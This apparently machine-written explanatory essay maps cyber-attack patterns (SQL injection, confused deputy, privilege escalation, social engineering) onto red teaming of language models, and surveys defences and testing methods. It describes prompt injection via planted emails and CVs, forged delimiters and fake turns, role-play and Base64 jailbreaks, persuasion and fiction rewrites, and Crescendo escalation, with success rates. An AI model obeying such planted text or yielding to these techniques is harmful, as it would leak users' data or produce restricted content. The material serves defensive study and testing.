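# How cyber-attack patterns carry over to the red teaming of language models: jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and edge cases

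## Security testing and language models: the background

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker would, with the owner's permission. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) traces the practice to military exercises and describes how computer security then adopted it. More recently, the companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun using it to learn how people might misuse or mislead their products. By then, security specialists already knew many kinds of attack, including slipping commands into data, posing as someone with more rights, dodging filters, feeding a program values at the limit of what it can handle, and breaking in by stages. Most of these have some counterpart in attacks on language models. The similarity is close in some cases and misleading in others, and judging it requires knowing the basic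 terms of both fields.

### Vulnerabilities, attack patterns and red teams

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps public catalogues of software flaws and of the attacks that use them. Its *CAPEC Glossary* defines the basic terms. A weakness is a condition in software or hardware that could, in the right circumstances, leave it open to attack. An exploit is an input or action that takes advantage of a weakness to do damage. Once an exploit exists, even if only in theory, the weakness counts as a vulnerability. An attack is an adversary's deliberate use of an exploit.

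Some websites let visitors download files by name without checking the name. The missing check is a weakness. A name that leads out of the public folder and into a private one is an exploit, and because such names exist, the site has a vulnerability. The trick works in much the same way on every site with this weakness, so it makes sense to describe it once. An attack pattern is a description of a recurring way to exploit one kind of weakness, independent of any single system.

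Attack patterns are modelled on the design patterns of software engineering, which are reusable solutions to common problems. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, attack patterns apply the same idea destructively, and analysts derive them from real exploits. MITRE records them at three levels of detail, from an abstract approach that mentions no particular technology to a full sequence of steps against a specific one. If any patterns carry over to language models, they will probably be the abstract ones, since the detailed steps depend on databases, file systems and network protocols that a model does not have.

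Whether a vulnerability matters depends on who might use it. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts the aims of attackers on generative AI into four groups: disrupting the service, making it work against its intended purpose, obtaining private information, and enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. Some attackers can only send queries, while others can alter a document or web page that the system will later read, tamper with the training data, or change the model itself. They may have a full copy of the model or know almost nothing about it.

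A routine security scan checks a system against a list of known flaws and reports any matches. A red team instead starts from a threat model and pursues the attacker's goal by any available route. NIST defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", which aims to improve security by showing what successful attacks would do and which defences work. The team and the system's owner first agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may test and how. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) calls the imitation of an adversary the defining feature of red teaming, and argues that AI red teams have been slow to adopt the formal procedures that go with it. The paper also points out that attackers target the weakest link in a system, whether that is a model or the ordinary software around it. A team that examines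 only the model is therefore not imitating a realistic attacker.

Scanners also exist for language models. Lempinen and colleagues list garak, a prominent one, and report that it relies heavily on fixed sets of attacks. A clean result from such a tool shows that those attacks failed on that occasion, which is useful but weak evidence that the model would withstand a person who reads its replies and tries something else.

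### What a language model reads and does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. All the text a model receives before it answers is its context, which has a maximum length.

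NIST describes several stages of training that most models go through before release. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of internet text. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example answers, collect human judgements of which answers are better, and use reinforcement learning to push the model towards the kind people preferred. Safety training is the part of this later work that changes the model so that it refuses certain requests. A guardrail is a separate filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Many guardrails are themselves language models, and NIST warns that attackers can fool them too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

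In a finished product the context has a structure. OpenAI (2025) describes it in the *Model Spec*, its public statement of how its models should behave: a conversation is a list of messages, each with a label for its source, such as the developer, the user or a tool. The application sets these labels, but before the model reads anything, software turns the messages into a sequence of tokens. The instructions that an application's developer places in the context before the user's message are the system prompt. (OpenAI itself calls these "developer messages" and keeps "system" for its own instructions. Most writers on security use "system prompt" more loosely.)

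Tools let a model take actions as well as write text. The developer lists and describes the available tools in the context. To use one, the model generates a message addressed to it. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues, perhaps using another tool, until it ends its turn. A model that can do this is an agent. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of a tool action that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

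Suppose a company sells an email assistant that reads a mailbox, summarises it and can send mail. The assistant uses a language model that the company rents from a larger AI developer. The company's system prompt explains the job and permits the assistant to send mail only when the mailbox's owner asks for it. One tool fetches messages, another sends them, and a guardrail checks the model's input and output. When the owner types a request for a summary of the morning's mail, the model calls the fetching tool, the application copies the new messages into the context, and the model writes the summary. The context then holds the company's instructions, the owner's request, and text that could come from anyone who knows the owner's address.

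### The context as C = (s, u, d)

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the fetched data. The fetched data includes retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and stored memories. Developers intend models to follow the instructions in s and u, and to treat everything in d as material to work on. If a fetched email contains an order, the assistant may mention the order in its summary but is not meant to follow it.

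Behind this lies a ranking of channels by authority, which Damianakis and Psounis compiled from the documents of several vendors. Applied to the email assistant, it looks like this:

| Authority | Channel | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's fixed rules and safety training | Refusing to help build a weapon, whoever asks |
| Full | The model provider's own instructions | Stricter rules for users under 18 |
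| High | The application developer's system prompt (s) | "Send mail only when the owner asks" |
| Medium | The user's message (u) | A request for a summary |
| Low or none | The model's earlier replies | Yesterday's summary |
| None | Fetched data (d), and text quoted inside a user's message | Every email in the mailbox |

The ranking is not a formal standard, and vendors disagree about some of it, particularly how much weight to give the model's own earlier replies. Training encourages models to respect the ranking but does not ensure that they do. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from text that a user typed. The software developer Simon Willison summarised their work in 2026.

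### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. It is direct if the attacker types it, so that it arrives in u, and indirect if it arrives inside fetched data, in d. Damianakis and Psounis put the attacker's problem as a formula. Let x be the attacker's text, k tokens long, from a vocabulary V, and let T(C, x) be the context with x placed in it. The model produces a response R, and a judge decides whether R meets the attacker's objective O. The attacker looks for the x that makes success most likely:

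sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Testers can't try them all, so they have good reason to look for patterns in the attacks that work.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The term describes an attack by what it defeats, the safety training in the top row of the table, while "prompt injection" describes an attack by its method, in which text from one channel overrides instructions that should outrank it or that belong to someone else.

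An attack can consist of prompt injection alone. In the running example of Damianakis and Psounis, an outsider wants an email assistant to send the owner's meeting notes to an outside address, and plants that instruction in an email. Safety training doesn't prevent this, because forwarding meeting notes is something the assistant might ordinarily do. The action is harmful only because the instruction came from the email rather than the owner. In a threat model for this case, the attacker can get an email into the mailbox, wants the notes, and knows roughly what kind of system prompt such an assistant has, but not its wording.

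Damianakis and Psounis give the "grandma" exploit as an example of a jailbreak without prompt injection. It hides a forbidden request inside a role-play about a kindly grandmother. If someone tries it on a model with no system prompt, the attacker is the only user and there is no instruction to override, so the attack, if it works, gets around only the model's training.

NIST describes a case that is both, in which an attacker injects a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt and gets the model to produce restricted output. With the email assistant, a user's message would override the company's instruction to deal only with mail and also get the underlying model to write something it should refuse to write for anyone.

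Sources disagree about how to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. NIST counts a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, which excludes one that arrives in a fetched document. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, has described jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media. Willison (2024) objected that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The grandma case seems to be a jailbreak that is not a prompt injection, at least if injection requires an instruction to override. The distinction also matters in practice, because the company behind the email assistant can limit the damage from a planted email by changing what the assistant may send and to whom, but it cannot retrain the rented model to refuse better.

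### Adversarial inputs and edge cases

An adversarial input is one whose form has been changed so that a model or a filter misreads it. The idea is older than chatbots. Researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier misclassify it with high confidence. Lempinen and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a classifier identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign. With text, the attacker might change the spelling, the characters or the language but keep the meaning.

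An edge case is a rare or extreme input on which a system was little trained or tested, and it may not involve an attacker. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. An email assistant that works the same way could drop the message in which everyone agreed on a date from a thread of several hundred replies, then write a fluent summary without it.

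These groups overlap because each is defined by a different feature of an input. NIST describes jailbreaks in which the attacker writes a forbidden request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits. The model can read the encoding, but its safety training may have included few requests in that form. Such an input is a jailbreak because it gets the model to answer a forbidden request, an adversarial input because its form was altered, and an edge case because safety training hardly covered it. If it also overrides an application's system prompt, it is a prompt injection too. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar overlap when they sorted 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks into six classes of their own, based on how the text was built. Only 38.3% of the templates fell into a single class. A tester who files each attack under one heading will lose track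 of what the test covered.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same context can produce a refusal in one run and compliance in the next. Lempinen and colleagues conclude that a single test is not enough, and that testers should repeat each test under the same conditions and combine the results, although every repetition takes computing time. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time. An attacker with free access to the assistant can keep trying, and sixty independent tries give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

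A model's rules are also learned, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software. On the download site, the repair is a line of code that checks file names, and anyone with the code can read it and see which requests it allows. A model has no such line that makes it refuse. OpenAI has published rules for its models, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents them as a target that the models do not yet fully meet. Training cannot cover every situation, and some rare ones appear only once very many people use a product. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation. If a model refuses a hundred versions of a request, a tester has evidence that it will refuse the next one, but no guarantee.

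Failures in language models are also hard to trace. Sinha and colleagues observe that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a missing check on input or a wrong access setting. If the email assistant sends the meeting notes to a stranger, its developer can see from the logs which email was in the context and which message went out, but not why the model followed that email when it had ignored others like it. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting how models work internally, though many problems remain open. Sinha and colleagues concede that some ordinary software is also opaque to outsiders, for instance when its maker keeps the source code secret. But the maker can still search the code for the mistake. The developer of a language model has only the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and so may be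 able to reproduce a failure long before anyone can say what else would trigger it.

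## SQL injection, confused deputies and prompt injection

Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he chose the name because in both cases an application joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one stream. Web developers have a complete fix for SQL injection, which would also work for prompt injection if the two problems were the same.

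### A textbook query and its repair

SQL is the language in which applications send commands to a database. Take a staff directory where a visitor types a surname and the site looks up the phone number. In a carelessly written version, the site pastes the surname into a command:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Garcia'
```

The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. Then a visitor types O'Brien:

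```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It reads the name as "O" and tries to run the rest as part of the SQL command, which fails, so the visitor, who meant no harm, gets an error message. An attacker would follow the apostrophe with valid SQL, such as a condition that is true for every row, and the site would return every number in the table.

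A parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement, ends the problem:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

The application sends this template to the database, which parses it to determine the structure of the command. The application sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the table. The database has already parsed the SQL by then, so it treats an apostrophe and anything after it as ordinary text. The repair works for every input, so nobody has to list the possible attacks.

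*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same flaw to early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. A caller could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce. The fix was again to separate signals from voice, so that no sound a caller made could be taken for a signal.

### The same steps with a CV

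In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers against relying on the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's application that instructs a model to score whether a candidate's CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The application joins its instructions and the CV, just as the staff directory joined the command and the surname, and the model may act on the hidden line.

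To apply the same repair here, the developer can send the instruction and the CV as separate, labelled messages. But the model still reads both, labels included, as one sequence of tokens. The database fixed the command before it received the surname, but a model has no such stage, so later text can still introduce new commands. The label on the CV and the hidden line both influence what the model writes next, and nothing guarantees that the label will have the stronger effect.

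David C's argument can be laid out in four premises:

1. A database engine handles instructions and data in different ways. Something similar holds for the other systems that suffer from this kind of flaw, such as web browsers.
2. The repairs that work, such as parameterised queries, enforce that difference.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
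4. Detecting attacks, training models to favour the real instructions and marking the data all try to lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, and that they should plan for a model that sometimes follows the wrong instructions. In the 2010s, SQL injection led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The NCSC fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into everything before considering injection.

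The third premise is right about how current models work, but it doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because a model could learn to treat labelled data differently even if nothing in its construction forces it to. Chen, Piet and colleagues start from the same history and draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that if prompt injection is one more case of mixing control with data, researchers should build the equivalent of a prepared statement and train models to respect it. The disagreement is over whether a learned boundary can be reliable enough against people trying to break it. That is an empirical question, and the results so far mostly support the NCSC's position.

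Another difficulty, which better models would not remove, is that an email, unlike a surname, sometimes contains a legitimate command. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the model should only describe the instruction, but if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report. The text is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is an attack.

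### The confused deputy

The NCSC prefers to compare prompt injection to a confused deputy instead, meaning a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gives the original example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to any file in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

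The classical fix is to pass the compiler an opened file instead of a file name. In the version that UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* teaches, a separate program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes it to the compiler. If that program has no right to open the billing file, it can't pass it on. Security specialists call the opened file a capability, meaning a reference that carries its own permission.

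The email assistant fits Hardy's story well. A stranger cannot send mail from the owner's account, but the assistant can, and the stranger can write to the assistant. The repair for the compiler doesn't carry over to language models. When the compiler receives files that are already open, it uses the right authority for each piece of output without having to work out whose it is. A model receives everyone's text in one context and has no dependable way to tie each request to the rights of the person behind it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to use ordinary code to restrict what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

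One rule that David C finds attractive came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. The assistant would therefore lose access to the sending tool while a stranger's email is in the context. That is safe, but the assistant could hardly answer anyone's mail. The Record notes that the rule's proponent accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

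### Script injection as the closer relative

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, object to the SQL comparison for another reason, which is that it makes prompt injection sound too mild. They compare it with SQL injection and two other relatives. In shell injection, the attacker's text reaches the program that runs an operating system's typed commands. In script injection, it reaches an interpreter for a language such as JavaScript or Python, for example when a comment on a web page contains code that other visitors' browsers then run. These are the main points of their comparison:

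| | SQL | Shell | Script | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What processes the attacker's text | Database engine | Operating system's shell | Language interpreter | Language model |
| Form of the attack | SQL | Shell commands | Program code | Ordinary language, in text, images or audio |
| Same input, same outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the attacker compromises | The database | The operating system | The application | The application |
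| Reach of the damage | The database | The whole system | Whatever the application can reach | Whatever the application can reach |

Prompt injection matches script injection on the last two rows, and both can end with the attacker running code of their choice. Brodt and colleagues therefore regard script injection as the closer relative, which is convincing as a claim about damage. A planted email can do little through an assistant that only writes summaries, but a great deal through one that can send mail and open files. But script injection also has dependable repairs, because a browser follows exact rules about what counts as code. Prompt injection differs from all three in lacking such repairs, which are the NCSC's concern.

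### Forged delimiters and fake turns

The attacker in the staff directory broke out of a quoted string by typing the closing quotation mark. Applications built on language models also use delimiters to mark where instructions end and data begins, or where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, and an attacker can forge them. An attacker can also fake a whole turn by planting text that contains an invented answer to the real task, followed by what looks like a new request, so that the first task seems finished.

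Chen, Piet and colleagues measured how much this helps, using two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and a harmless goal, making the model print a set word. The attack success rate was the share of 208 test tasks in which the model obeyed the planted instruction. It was only 6% on Llama-7B and 5% on Mistral-7B when the instruction was inserted into the data as is, but 96% on both with a fake turn that copied the application's own delimiters.

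Forged delimiters with small changes, such as a different number of marks or a misspelt word, still succeeded up to 96% of the time. Unrelated delimiters succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 71% on Mistral. A developer can find and neutralise every quotation mark in the input to a database because the database responds only to that exact character, but a model also responds to text that resembles the start of a new turn, and there is no complete list of such text.

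Part of the fix for SQL injection carries over to language models. Software can reserve special tokens for the real delimiters and remove anything from outside text that would produce them. An email can then never create a genuine new turn, though it can still contain a convincing imitation of one.

### Marking the data

The simplest defence is to make the data look different from the instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document. Datamarking inserts a marker throughout the text, for instance by replacing every space. Encoding converts the document to a format such as Base64. In each case the system prompt describes the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

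The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. Datamarking did not measurably harm the model's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding greatly worsened the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made mistakes in decoding, but had little effect on the stronger GPT-4.

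Hines and colleagues do not recommend plain delimiters, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can forge them. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker each time. The attacker's chance of guessing a marker of k characters, each drawn from N possible characters, is 1 in Nᵏ. However, a marker that is hard to guess doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the marked text as data. They also admit that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works.

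Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a defence that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the model may simply have failed to recognise the attack, without learning much about where the text came from.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) then tested spotlighting against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust their attacks to it. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in its data. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time, and people in a public competition found 265 successful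 attacks against spotlighting. Spotlighting takes little effort and stops careless attackers, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

### Training on structured queries

StruQ, a system built by Chen, Piet and colleagues, attempts a real counterpart of the parameterised query. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately. A front end removes any copies of its reserved delimiters from the data, then uses those delimiters to join the two parts. The model is trained on examples, half of which the researchers left unchanged. In the other half, they added an extra instruction to any data an example included, sometimes inside a fake turn. The correct answer always ignores the extra instruction.

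None of the hand-written attacks then succeeded more than 2% of the time. On a test that compares answers with those of a reference model, Llama's score did not fall and Mistral's dropped only slightly, from 80.0% to 78.7%. But computer-optimised attacks against Llama still succeeded in 58% of cases, down from 97%. In later tests by Nasr and colleagues, an adaptive attacker succeeded in every case they tried.

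Training can also teach the wrong rule. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier method that always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, which in many agent tasks was the user's request. It often returned nothing, and completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 59.8% for the untrained model. When the researchers put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning, task completion rose to 84.5%. Against the Meta-SecAlign model, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search.

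The failure with the last instruction occurred because the model had learned to go by an instruction's position. The developers wanted it to go by the source, but both rules had worked equally well in training. A learned boundary can differ in this way from the one developers want, whereas with a parameterised query the database applies the rule the developer wants.

### Enforcing the separation outside the model

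If the model cannot keep instructions separate from data, the software around it might. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name. For example, it can instruct the application to display "summary 1" without reading the summary.

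Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a gap in this design and built CaMeL to close it. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The quarantined model extracts the address, but a planted instruction can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model never reads the address, so it sends the reminder to the wrong person.

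In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program, and a special interpreter runs it and records where each value came from. Before any tool runs, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, and the policy can block the message or require the owner's approval. The records are a form of capability, so this is close to Hardy's repair, applied where ordinary code can enforce it.

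*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the central guarantee that the agent's sequence of tool calls stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. If the user asks for a summary, the plan contains no step that sends mail, and no email can add one.

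The guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to the third, which sent messages. An instruction planted in the database reached the third agent in the summary. That agent treated the summary as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The attack failed when the agents passed data through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and never with the separate channel.

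CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On a benchmark of industrial tasks shared among several agents, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Someone also has to write and update the security policies. Willison worries about this work, and about owners who face so many approval requests that they click yes to everything.

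Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs with the same aim: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Applied to the email assistant, they come to this:

| Pattern | Restriction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing in fetched mail can do harm, but the model cannot summarise it |
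| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any mail | Planted text can change what a message says or who receives it |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only, say, yes or no | An email can falsify the answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads mail | Planted text can tamper with a draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the mail | Planted text can change a message's contents |
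| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It targets injections in the request, so planted mail needs another defence |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these designs by reasoning through ten applications, without measuring them. For an email assistant, they favour plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. These should leave the assistant nearly as useful, because it rarely needs to choose its actions based on strangers' mail. They also consider asking the owner to confirm every message, and warn against exempting mail to the owner's colleagues, because a planted email might make the assistant ask a colleague to approve something dangerous without any data leaving the company.

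All of these designs protect the choice of actions better than the content of those actions. To test this weakness, Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases in which every attack had failed against GPT-5.6-Luna, even without a defence. They had a model rewrite the cases so that the planted text stayed on the user's topic, applied only under some condition, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. The undefended model now failed in 17.5% of cases. With CaMeL, only one case (2.5%) failed, but the agent completed just 27.5% of the users' tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, 7.5% of cases failed and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. Forty cases are too few to rank the defences, and PromptArmor was not tested against an adaptive attacker, but the results show that a model with a perfect score on a standard benchmark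 can still have a real weakness.

### Tests for the email assistant

A tester can begin by listing every place where an outsider's text enters the context. For the email assistant, these include the sender's name, the subject line, the body and any attachments, plus images and calendar invitations if the assistant reads them. Each channel needs its own planted instruction, because a developer may have marked the body as data and forgotten the subject line. The instruction can be harmless, such as a request to send a fixed phrase to an address the testers control. Some of the planted mail should come from a colleague's account, since many systems treat internal senders as trusted. Some should also contain an imitation turn.

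Tests also need to vary the owner's request. An injected instruction that applies only when the owner asks to pay an invoice will do nothing during a summary, so a test that only asks for summaries will miss it. At least one test should have the owner ask the assistant to do what an email says, because a refusal would show that the assistant's defence is blocking legitimate work.

Testers should then check the log of tool calls as well as what the assistant wrote, because the text alone can make a successful defence look like a failure or hide a successful attack. Hines and colleagues rightly count a summary that mentions a suspicious instruction as a success for the defence if the model still did its job. The assistant may also write a perfect summary but quietly send a message to a stranger. Chang and colleagues describe a report that goes to the owner's supervisor, as requested, and also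 to the attacker, so a test that checked only whether the supervisor received it would miss the attack.

Checking the names of the tools isn't enough either. If the owner asked the assistant to send a report, a call to the sending tool is expected, and the attack may change only the recipient or the attached file. The tester has to compare both with what the owner authorised. Some attacks involve no unexpected action. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, a planted instruction makes the assistant report an invoice of $500 as $50. The log looks normal, and the only way to catch the error is to check the summary against the original invoice.

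## Impersonation, privilege escalation and jailbreaks

A planted email works because a model cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading. Someone who talks to the model directly can exploit the same weakness by lying about who they are or why they are asking, which security specialists call social engineering. Brodt and colleagues argue that when this deception gets a model to drop its safety training, it amounts to privilege escalation, another old attack. The two attacks have different remedies, so the choice of comparison affects what a developer should fix.

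### Gaining rights in ordinary security

An operating system gives every account a set of permissions. Ordinary users can open their own files, while an administrator, called root on many systems, can open and change nearly everything. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks the permissions of the account running the program. In privilege escalation, an attacker with a weak account gains the rights of a stronger one, for instance by exploiting a bug in a program that runs as root. The attacker can then open files that the system previously refused to open, whatever they contain.

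Social engineering targets a person who already has the permissions an attacker needs, rather than the permissions themselves. A caller who claims to be from head office is using false authority. One who says the auditors need the payroll file by noon is using a pretext, an invented story that makes the request seem routine. Others ask for something trivial, such as a manager's name, and then for a little more each time, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. Companies train staff to notice these tricks, but it is safer to have a procedure that works however convincing the caller sounds, such as calling back on a known number or requiring a second signature.

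### Claimed roles and fictional settings

A chatbot user who claims to be a doctor may be telling the truth, but the model usually has only the text to judge by. Early jailbreaks often also gave the model a role, such as a character with no rules, or hid the request in a story, as the "grandma" exploit does. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) built a taxonomy of human persuasion techniques and trained a model to use them to rewrite harmful requests.

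Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven persuasion techniques on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for help making six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that left the technique out, and the researchers ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance averaged 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

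| Technique | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie with the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A deadline | 54% | 63% |
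| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour from the user | 24% | 31% |

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the results depended heavily on how they worded each technique. The baseline was high partly because they chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. They did this because persuasion can't show much effect on a request that always gets the same answer. The study is therefore good evidence that persuasion changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how likely a typical dangerous request is to succeed.

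Why persuasion works is less clear. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing that people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that later training rewards models for being agreeable. The models they tested could reason before answering, and this reasoning sometimes identified the flattery as such. An earlier experiment with an older model that could not reason found a much larger effect, with compliance rising from 33.4% to 72.1%, but it included an easier request, to insult the user.

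Fiction can have an even larger effect. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) trained a small model to rewrite harmful requests as tasks for people such as screenwriters and game designers, then tested it on 200 new requests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied with 1.5% of the requests when asked directly and 81.0% after they were rewritten. The same rewritten requests succeeded 79.5% of the time on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Llama figure includes answers that a separate filter removed after the model wrote them. Ntais counted these as successes because a user might read the text as it appeared.

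Some 2026 models are much harder to fool this way. Franco (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on three of Anthropic's models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. An attacking model rewrote each request with a persuasive reason or setting, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. A single attempt succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Fixed templates, including a well-known role-play character, almost never worked on the two models they were tested on.

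Fable 5.1's higher rate seems to reflect a real decline in resistance, but the size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer model to attack it. With persuasion and an automated search counted together, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer in 45.6% of attempts on requests about psychological manipulation, but it never did on requests to develop software exploits. A company that upgrades the model behind its email assistant can't assume that the new version resists everything the old one did.

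### Conversations that build up by degrees

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, turned the foot-in-the-door technique into an attack called Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless question on the general subject, then refers to the model's last answer in each later message and asks for slightly more. No single message has to look dangerous, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can easily miss the attack.

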